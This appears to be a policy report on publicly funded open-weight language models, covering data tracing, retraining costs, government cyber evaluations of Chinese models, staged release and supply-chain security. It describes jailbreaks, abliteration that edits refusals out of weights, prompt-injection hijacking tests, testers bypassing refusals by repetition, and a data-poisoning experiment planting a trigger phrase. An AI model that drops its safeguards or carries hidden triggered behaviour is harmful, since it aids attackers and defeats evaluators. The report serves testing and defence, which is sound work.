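A text search may be enough to trace a wrong fact to its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. The tool looks up phrases in an alphabetical index of the training text. For an answer of *L* tokens and a training text of *N* tokens, this takes about *L* log *N* steps, so doubling the training text barely slows the search. The tool keeps the most distinctive matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

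A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show the document caused the answer. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code passages longer than 15 tokens and found that it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source, because renaming a variable breaks the match.

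To prove that certain examples caused a behaviour, the staff have to retrain the model without them. Even then, chance differences between training runs can blur the result, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out. The hub should therefore also retrain without a random set of the same size. Let *b*(*D*) be how often the model misbehaves after training on data *D*, *S* the suspect examples and *R* the random ones. The effect of the suspect examples is then

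*b*(*D* without *R*) − *b*(*D* without *S*),

averaged over several runs. If the model misbehaves 20% of the time without the random examples and 8% without the suspect ones, the suspects account for 12 percentage points.

Tracing methods often fail this test. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that, of many standard methods tried on Olmo models, none beat removing examples at random on most behaviours. For instance, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% of documents these methods selected did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often.

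The same experiments may explain why. Training on a narrow part of the data reproduced most of the assistant-like behaviours, so the model had probably learned them during pretraining and needed only a little more training to show them. Refusal was an exception, which fits Goodfire's result. A hub can reasonably offer to investigate sudden changes in what a model refuses, but it should not promise to trace every failure.

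Once the staff have corrected the data, they retrain from the copy of the model saved before the faulty stage. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. The stages after pretraining took about nine of those days, so repeating all of them would cost roughly $440,000, about a sixth of the cost of training from scratch.

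Extending a single stage can be cheaper still. Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1* reports that Ai2 continued the final stage for another 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. The model gained more than 20 points on a test of following precise instructions. But even these sums can be too much. In Ai2's technical notes, *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, the engineers explain that they wrote the 7B thinking model's identity into its standard prompt, later changed their minds, and "couldn't afford to retrain" the model.

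Before release, the staff run regression tests, which check whether the new version has become worse at anything the old one did well. Suppose the old version reads 950 of 1,000 discharge letters correctly and the new one reads 940. If *w* letters went from right to wrong and *r* went from wrong to right, a standard check is

*z* = (*w* − *r*) / √(*w* + *r*),

where a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 new errors and 20 corrections, *z* is 1.4, so the drop may be bad luck. The same rates on 4,000 letters would give 2.8, which is hard to dismiss. Someone should also read the new errors, because one tenfold overdose matters more than a dozen misspelt drug names. The tests must include harmful requests too, both those the clinic reported and others that the old version refused.

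The hub then publishes the corrected model under a new version number, with a note on what changed. It should keep the old version available for reproducing earlier results. Ai2 did this with the OLMo 2 models that had the tokenizer fault, which are still online with "preview" in their names.

### Old versions and adapted models

The Department of Energy expects that its laboratories may need to preserve a particular version of a model for years. A materials scientist who publishes a result in 2027 may have to reproduce it in 2031. Saving the weights is easy, but a model's answers also depend on its tokenizer, the software that runs it and the template that formats each prompt. For example, the template for Olmo 3's 7B thinking model changed slightly between training stages because of what Ai2 calls "a minor miscommunication". Ai2 now keeps a record of which template goes with which model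 and a script that compares the templates.

Users who adapt a model need to know what got worse as well as what improved. In *Concept Influence*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a public collection of conversations. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38% to 67%, but harmful outputs also increased by about 2%. Training on only the 5% of the data that seemed safest produced a model just as capable and less harmful. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that users can sometimes make a model more useful without giving up safety.

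Flaws in shared data can spread to the models trained on it. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* examines the roughly 260,000 pairs of answers that Ai2 published for training Olmo models. Training other models on these pairs improved their general performance but made them more willing to comply with certain harmful requests. Outsiders could find this weakness because the data were public, but models already trained on the data may have the same weakness. A hub that publishes training data should therefore keep a list of known users and tell them about faults.

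### Genesis-Science-1's planned work records

The Department of Energy does not plan to publish the training data for Genesis-Science-1, so outsiders will not be able to trace the model's errors to that data. Instead, the department and Arcee plan to record what the model does during each job.

They will train the model in "workbenches", which are copies of real scientific working conditions. Each contains the code, data, tools and documentation for a research task, along with its logs, partial results and failures. The first workbenches will cover areas such as materials science and energy systems. Arcee AI particularly wants messy material, such as compiler errors and unfinished runs, because polished benchmarks leave it out.

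A separate control system will run approved tools in isolated environments, save progress and manage retries. It will also record the prompts, tool calls, code changes, datasets and conclusions from each job. If the model repairs an old Fortran program that then predicts a melting point 40 degrees too high, a physicist could search the record for the code change that caused the error and check whether the model had continued despite a failed test.

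Scientists will judge whether each result is sound and has enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it. To succeed, the model must take a job from plan to final report, change its approach when the evidence changes and recover when a tool fails. This tests usefulness much better than exam questions do, but it takes a lot of expert time, and few physicists will want to read all the entries from a long job, which could number in the thousands.

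In July 2026, Arcee promised to release a model with about a trillion parameters "later this year". There was no sign of it by early December, so nobody outside the project can yet say whether the workbenches make a model more reliable.

### Studying large models remotely

Many researchers who want to know why a model fails cannot afford to run it. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University leads with funding from the National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models that researchers can study remotely.

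*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) introduced NNsight, which is free software, and the NDIF service. A researcher uses NNsight to write a short program that specifies which of a model's internal values to read or change. For example, the researcher can alter how the model represents one word and see whether its answer changes. NDIF runs the program on a shared copy of the model and sends back the results, whereas an ordinary chatbot service returns only the model's answer.

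Researchers have used such experiments to study how Llama models track what different characters in a story believe. Similar work might one day explain why a model confuses two patients in the same letter, but it is still basic research and does not give a hospital a way to repair its model. NDIF needs only a model's weights, so it can support research on Chinese and American models whose training data are secret.

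### What publicly supported models have delivered

Ai2 has produced most of the results so far. It counts its Olmo language models and its Molmo models, which also take images and video, among the outputs of OMAI, the project funded by NSF and NVIDIA. OMAI's own computers began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Olmo 3 and Molmo 2 were released before that, in late 2025, so they are better evidence of Ai2's skill than of what the new machines will add.

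Ettinger and colleagues compared the strongest Olmo 3 model with Apertus and with Alibaba's Qwen 3. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Apertus Instruct 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
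| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 37.3 |

Olmo came close to Qwen overall, even though Ai2 trained it on about one-sixth as much text. Olmo's largest lead was on IFBench, a test Ai2 designed, and it trailed Qwen by ten points on science.

The comparison puts Apertus at a disadvantage because Olmo 3.1 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Apertus does not, which matters greatly in competition mathematics. Ai2's previous model, which was not trained to do this, scored only 0.9% on the same mathematics test. The tests also don't measure the main attraction of Apertus, its coverage of more than a thousand languages. But Apertus also scored lower than Ai2's previous model on general knowledge, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

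Ai2 has also made models more efficient. The 8-billion-parameter Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on important tests, and Olmo Hybrid matched earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists Bolmo, a version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 briefly trained further to read individual bytes instead of pieces of words. *Nature* published the technique in October 2026.

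These are good results for a nonprofit, but the models are small. The largest Olmo has 32 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese open-weight models have trillions. Ai2 did not announce an Olmo 4 between August and November 2026, but in October it released software for training much larger models.

### Does anyone use them?

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) criticise "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". They blame bureaucracy, a lack of risk capital and product skills, and worries about copyright. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note that public funders sometimes pay to train a model but seldom pay to run it. NDIF is one of the few exceptions. Most people cannot use a large model unless someone else hosts it.

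Downloads mostly support the criticism. Tan and colleagues counted 6 million monthly downloads for Llama 3.1 8B in May 2025 and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B. In March 2026, the counters on Ai2's *OLMo 2* page showed 515,000 downloads for the 1-billion-parameter model but only 4,330 for the 32-billion-parameter chat version. The smaller model is a starting point for further training, not a chatbot, so many of its downloads probably came from researchers and automated systems.

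Download counts miss other kinds of use. Ai2 reports that Danish Foundation Models based a new design on Ai2's FlexOlmo method and that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses IFBench. Ai2 also estimates that exploratory work can take 82% of the effort of training a model. When Ai2 publishes that work, other laboratories can avoid repeating it, even if they never download an Olmo model. Still, a government that funded a model to serve hospitals and schools should not count citations as success.

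Missing hosting and product work are less clearly the cause. Companies already host popular open-weight models such as Qwen because customers pay for them, so a publicly funded model that nobody hosts may be too weak to attract customers. *Airbus for AI* unintentionally provides evidence for this explanation. Mistral had a polished chatbot, private investors and a sympathetic home market, yet in July 2025 it had less than 4% of the French market, while ChatGPT had about 80% worldwide. Better hosting would help a good model that few people can run, but it would do little for one that fails at the tasks people want done.

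A funder could test fairly cheaply which explanation applies by hosting a public model free for six months beside a leading open-weight model, with the same interface and support, and seeing which one hospitals and agencies choose. If they choose the public model, it was short of hosting. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on improving the public model or adapting a stronger one.

### Two proposals for increasing use

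*If open source is to win, it must go public* calls for public funding throughout a model's life, including for hosting, adaptation and collecting user data. Institutions accountable to the public, such as national laboratories and universities, would host and maintain the models, and companies would make commitments on openness and safety. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other companies would also gain if taxpayers paid for running open models. A funder could limit that gain by subsidising schools, clinics and researchers directly instead of lowering the price for everyone.

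*Airbus for AI* proposes a jointly owned company, modelled on the aircraft maker that several European governments built up. Its members would share the expensive early training and offer a single service ("one API, not twenty"). Each country would then adapt the models to its own languages and run them in its own data centres. Tan and colleagues want to start with about four laboratories, avoid permanent national quotas and agree in advance how to close the company if it fails.

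They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with 100,000 chip-hours, worth about $150,000. At $200,000 a year each, the staff would cost another $500,000, so a trial would be cheap. The larger risk is that a company dependent on sales will neglect tamper resistance, as other companies do, so its public owners would have to fund that work separately.

### Adapting a strong model or training a new one

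*Airbus for AI* proposes building its first product on existing open models, because plenty are already good enough. Adapting a model also costs less than training a new one. A hub could spend $226,000, the estimated cost of Ai2's extra training for Olmo 3.1, on adapting a leading model for hospitals. Training even a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch costs about twelve times as much, and the result would be weaker than models people can already download.

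Arcee AI, which used to adapt other developers' models and now trains its own, argues that a bank or national laboratory needs to know who trained a model, what licence covers it, and which country's laws apply to the developer. Adapting another developer's model also makes errors harder to repair. A hub that adapts Qwen can inspect and correct the data it added, but it cannot trace a mistake Qwen learned during pretraining back to the training data. It can only train the model further to correct the mistake and test whether it comes back.

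For most users, adapting a strong model is the better use of public money. Fully open models are worth training mainly for research into how errors arise and how to correct them, and that research needs models large enough for the findings to apply to the ones people use. Marin, another fully open project, is attempting this. In September 2026 it began using donated computing time to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, the run takes a little over twice as much computation as pretraining Olmo 3 32B. The project has made its code, experiments and training logs public, so outsiders can look for faults during training.

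## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

Because nobody can recall published weights, someone has to test a model before its release, preferably someone who did not build it.

A public testing service would choose the threats, set a budget for the testers' effort and test the model as supplied. It would then modify the model as an attacker or an ordinary user might, test it again, work out how uncertain the results are, report them and decide whether to release the model. Two government bodies already do much of this: UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Between May and July 2026 they published four evaluations of Chinese open-weight models. The evaluations give detailed results for the models as supplied, but the two bodies published no results for a model whose safeguards they had removed.

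### Threats and effort

A useful threat description specifies a person, a goal and some resources. For example, an IT worker with two years' experience and $500 tries to break into a small firm's network. A question like "Can this model help criminals?" is too vague to test. The service should finalize its list of threats before it sees any results, so that nobody can drop threats on which a model does badly.

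UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses 70 short hacking tasks grouped by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a technically minded beginner, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert. A model that solves the expert tasks lets a beginner do things that normally take a decade to learn, while one that solves only the beginner tasks saves a beginner some time.

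Testers who try harder usually find more. AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For attacks on a simulated company network, it allowed 100 million tokens per run. Equal token budgets are fair for comparing models, but an attacker's budget is in money. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run.

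If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Repetition does not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, so testers should record where each run fails as well as how many succeed.

### What the official evaluations found

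In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Their scores were much closer on a public set of graduate-level science questions, at 90% and 96%.

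CAISI combined the scores with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability *p* that the model solves the task satisfies

*p* / (1 − *p*) = exp(*θ* − *δ*).

Software then finds the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. It should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Overall, CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

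The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its hacking ability was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

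CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But when testers asked it to develop attacks step by step without stating a malicious purpose, it did not refuse in any of the ten tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did.

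AISI tested the same two models on hacking alone. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. It did less well on The Last Ones, a simulated network where a 32-step attack across about 20 computers would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

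The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, which Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

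On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker.

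### Why resistance to harmful prompts says little

Jailbreak tests cover attackers who can only send prompts, which is reasonable for a hosted chatbot but not for a downloaded model, because anyone who has the weights can change them. One common way to remove refusals is abliteration, which involves finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing it out of the weights.

Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another refuses 20%. If a day's work makes both comply with everything, an attacker will choose the more capable one. The 99% figure is still useful to a hospital that runs the model unmodified and wants to know how it will respond to casual misuse, but it is almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do. CAISI acknowledges this in its GLM-5.2 assessment, where it describes the prompt results as a lower bound on how easily people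 could misuse the model.

In a hijacking attack, a stranger hides instructions in an email or document, hoping the model will read and obey them. A model's resistance to these attacks does protect its users, because the stranger cannot change the model's weights. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by repeating the requests. That may not work in biology, where models tend to refuse more firmly. A tester who records only refusals cannot tell whether the model has the relevant knowledge.

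The service should therefore repeat its tests after four kinds of modification:

1. Remove the refusals with a public method.
2. Fine-tune the model on harmless data, as a hospital would, and check which safeguards survive.
3. Fine-tune it on harmful material that the chosen attacker could realistically obtain.
4. Connect it to search, software tools and a program that keeps it working on long tasks.

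It should do this at several budgets, perhaps $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and report the worst result at each. Four modifications at three budgets produce 12 versions to test. At the advertised price for GLM-5.2, ten runs of each version on The Last Ones would cost about $5,500 in total. The main expense is more likely to be paying people who can modify a large model competently.

OpenAI did some of this work on gpt-oss before releasing it. But a developer that wants to release its model can stop testing after a few weak attacks and truthfully report that the safeguards held.

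### How sure the testers can be

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which gives only a very rough estimate of its true success rate, with a standard 95% interval of 0.3% to 45%. Even when a model fails all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3/*n*, or 7% for 41 attempts. That calculation also treats the 41 ExploitBench tasks as a random sample of the flaws an attacker might find, which they are not.

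A small difference between two models' scores is often not evidence that one is better. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, but each score has a standard error of about five points.

Scores also depend on how testers set up the model. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one two weeks later, a difference of nearly three standard errors. Statistical margins account for chance variation between test runs but not for differences in set-up. UK AISI believes its set-up led it to slightly underestimate the open models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

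When a decision is irreversible, the service should judge a model by the upper end of the interval, not the middle. This also gives developers a reason to pay for more test runs, since a larger sample narrows the interval.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Testers estimate how many months an open model is behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their release dates. Estimates for the same two open models range from two months to more than seven.

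| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek selected | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
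| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Most of the variation comes from the tasks. The gap looks small on older public benchmarks because every leading model does well on them. It looks larger on private tests, either because they are harder or because developers have trained on material that resembles the public benchmarks. The gap is also larger on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI cannot tell whether the open models stalled on its network because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

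A gap in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Two months later, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind by date, but its ExploitBench score was well under half of Mythos Preview's.

UK AISI treats the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The gap is worth measuring for that reason, but it is a poor basis for a release decision, because a model may be dangerous even eight months behind the frontier, or harmless in the respects that matter only a month behind. These measurements are also becoming outdated, since Moonshot AI and Z.ai have released newer models.

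### Objections to the evaluations

**PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it and have to trust that its questions are fair.** CAISI keeps it private because developers could otherwise train on it. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results and plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which suggests that it ran the model properly. These are decent answers, but an independent laboratory should also run the private questions.

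**The choice of comparison model can change the conclusion.** For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded US models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. For each task that both models reliably solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Both comparisons are legitimate, so a testing service should publish several and explain how it chose them.

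**CAISI tested closed models without the filters that the public versions have.** This measured the models' full abilities, which makes sense for comparing technical progress. But an attacker has to choose between an open model without safeguards and a closed model with its filters on. Closed models therefore give an attacker less of a practical advantage than the measured gap suggests, and for some tasks the open model may be the better choice.

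**CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to succeed.** National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants people around the world to adopt US-built open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). CAISI's results do not look like propaganda, since it reported that DeepSeek's model was often cheaper and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. But a government can influence an evaluation without changing any scores, by choosing what to test and when to publish.

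UK AISI provides a partial check, though Britain is a close ally of the United States and depends on American companies for access to closed models. That access became less certain in September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials review new models before the British institute tested them. If British testers get closed models later, they will also be later in measuring how far open models lag behind.

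To answer many of these objections in advance, testers should report the exact file tested, the settings, the number of attempts, the cost, every modification and the threats they did not examine. CAISI does part of this well. For example, it explains that it ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently. Testers should not publish working attacks or instructions for the most effective modifications, but they should let another government institute see them.

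### What the US government decided in August 2026

The White House has a separate process for reviewing advanced models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access. Officials previewed the framework to companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Reviews last 30 days.

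The exclusion may not be permanent. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told executives at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

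The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The August exclusion therefore seems to still apply in December 2026, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the text. Small developers are at a particular disadvantage because officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, as Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

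A later agreement may also bring some scrutiny. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish open-weight models, were among the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that the signatories had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. But auditors who check a company's internal controls do not necessarily try to break its models.

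*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the exclusion. It argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and that a single checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. The lifecycles do differ, but because a pre-release review is the last chance to stop a dangerous open model, the difference supports a separate review with modification tests rather than an exemption.

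American policy is now lopsided. CAISI publishes detailed evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, while the government's pre-release framework leaves out American ones.

### Staged release and tiered standards

In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps and tests the model between them. A hub might start with government testers on secure computers, continue with vetted researchers, then offer the model to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. The hub can reverse every step except the last. During the hosted stage, it can see how people try to misuse the model, which laboratory tests may not predict.

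Kimi K3's release shows that a short first stage achieves little. The institutes had 11 days between the model's launch and the planned release of its weights, which was enough time for only a selective set of tests. Someone else hosted the model, which also limited the tests they could run. Removing refusals or fine-tuning a model generally requires the weights, so testers need secure access to them well before publication.

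Tiered standards match the amount of testing to what a model can do. Without them, a small translation model would face the same months of testing as a leading programming model. One possible set of tiers follows.

| Result after modification | Further tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger on any chosen threat than open models already available, and below the danger limit | A short check by an outside tester | Publish the weights |
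| Stronger than available open models, but below the danger limit | A second team repeats the modification tests | Publish after warning defenders |
| Above the danger limit | Tests of new safeguards | Keep the weights private; offer hosted or restricted access |

The danger limit has to be absolute rather than relative to existing models. If the only rule were that a new model could be at most 5% more capable than the best one already available, ten releases that each used the full allowance would make open models 63% more capable without anyone having approved a large increase.

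Developers will also design models to score just below a limit. Independent testers can make this harder by keeping some test questions secret and changing them between models.

### A model that passes, then fails

Suppose a hub has trained a model to repair hospital software. The testing service is worried that an IT worker with a few thousand dollars could use it to break into a small company. The service runs 200 attacks with the model on simulated networks and sets a danger limit of a 20% success rate. The model passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for its success rate is below that limit.

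| Version | Successful attacks out of 200 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's model as supplied | 4 | 2% |
| Refusals removed for $50 | 18 | 9% |
| Also fine-tuned on public hacking exercises for $5,000 | 50 | 25% |
| Best available open model after the same treatment | 30 | 15% |

The hub's model passes easily as supplied. After fine-tuning, it fails because its interval runs from 19% to 31%. It also adds to what attackers can already do, since its ten-point lead over the best available open model is unlikely to be due to chance.

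The hub could delay the release for three months. The delay would help only if someone used the time, because the model itself would not change. For example, software companies might fix the kinds of flaw the model exploited. Meanwhile, hospitals would have to keep using weaker tools.

The hub could offer **restricted research access**. If it sent the weights to 30 universities and each had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. Remote access through a service like NDIF would reduce this risk if the operator blocked programs that copy the weights out.

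**Retraining** would be the best solution if it worked. The hub could go back to a saved copy and change the later stages of training. For Olmo 3, those stages cost about a sixth as much as starting again. But a retrained model might be worse at hacking only because it had become worse at programming in general, so the hub would also have to check that the model could still repair hospital software.

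**Full release** would give every hospital the model immediately and let outsiders improve it. It would also give attackers the extra ability permanently.

In this case the hub should probably host the model for hospitals, give researchers remote access and try retraining the model on a small budget. It should test the model again in three months against the best open models then available. Hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside service would lose out, but the hub could offer them a smaller model that had passed the same tests after modification.

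### If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent anyway

Holding a model back may seem pointless if a Chinese company will soon release an equally capable one. The institutes had no power to stop Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi K3, and the American framework depends on voluntary cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

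The expected release of an equivalent foreign model makes the hub's decision matter less, but it does not change which choice is better. Suppose the foreign model will appear in *T* months, and until then releasing the hub's model would cause harm worth *h* a month and bring benefits worth *b* a month. Holding the hub's model back avoids harm of *hT* but gives up benefits of *bT*. If *h* is greater than *b*, waiting is worthwhile whether *T* is two months or twenty.

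It can change the choice if waiting has a lasting cost. Companies that adopt the foreign model in the meantime may never switch back, for example. If that loss is worth *s*, the hub should hold its model back only when

*T*(*h* − *b*) > *s*.

If the net harm is $2 million a month and the lasting loss is $5 million, waiting makes sense only if the foreign model is more than two and a half months away. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, but a hub that uses this argument should at least state its own estimates. Forecasts of foreign releases can also be wrong, and a hub that waits unnecessarily can still publish later.

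According to Axios, US officials have considered other tools for dealing with foreign models, including trade restrictions, an official warning against Chinese models, and making American hosting companies liable for security breaches. These measures might reduce use by law-abiding firms, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints.

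A testing service can at least examine foreign models as soon as they appear, using the same modifications and budgets as for domestic ones. Defenders would learn what attackers had gained, and companies would know more about the models they were adapting. However, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Testers also need separate methods to find behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden, because a model can pass every capability and refusal test if none of them includes the input that triggers it.

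## Securing model files and software, and fixing flaws after release

A hospital that chooses a carefully tested model can still download a compromised one. An attacker may have planted a hidden behaviour during training, put malicious code in the download, or uploaded an imitation under a familiar name. The software that runs the model can also have flaws.

| Point of attack | What can go wrong | Main defence | What the defence can miss |
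|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An outsider plants documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Records of every source; screening for odd documents | Poisoned text that looks normal |
| Training and adaptation | An insider, or a firm that adapts the model, adds a backdoor | Control over who can change the model; backdoor scanning | Triggers that work only some of the time |
| Model file | The file runs a program when someone opens it | A format that holds only numbers | Malicious code elsewhere in the download |
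| Download | An attacker swaps the file or imitates the developer | Digital signatures | Flaws in a model that its developer signed in good faith |
| Software that runs the model | A bug lets an attacker take over the machine | Fast updates; isolation from other systems | Bugs that nobody has reported |

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, and anyone can put up a website. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a joint experiment on how much poisoned text an attacker would need. As a harmless stand-in for a real attack, they tried to make models produce gibberish in response to a short phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the phrase, then random words.

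The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The poisoning did not work reliably with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

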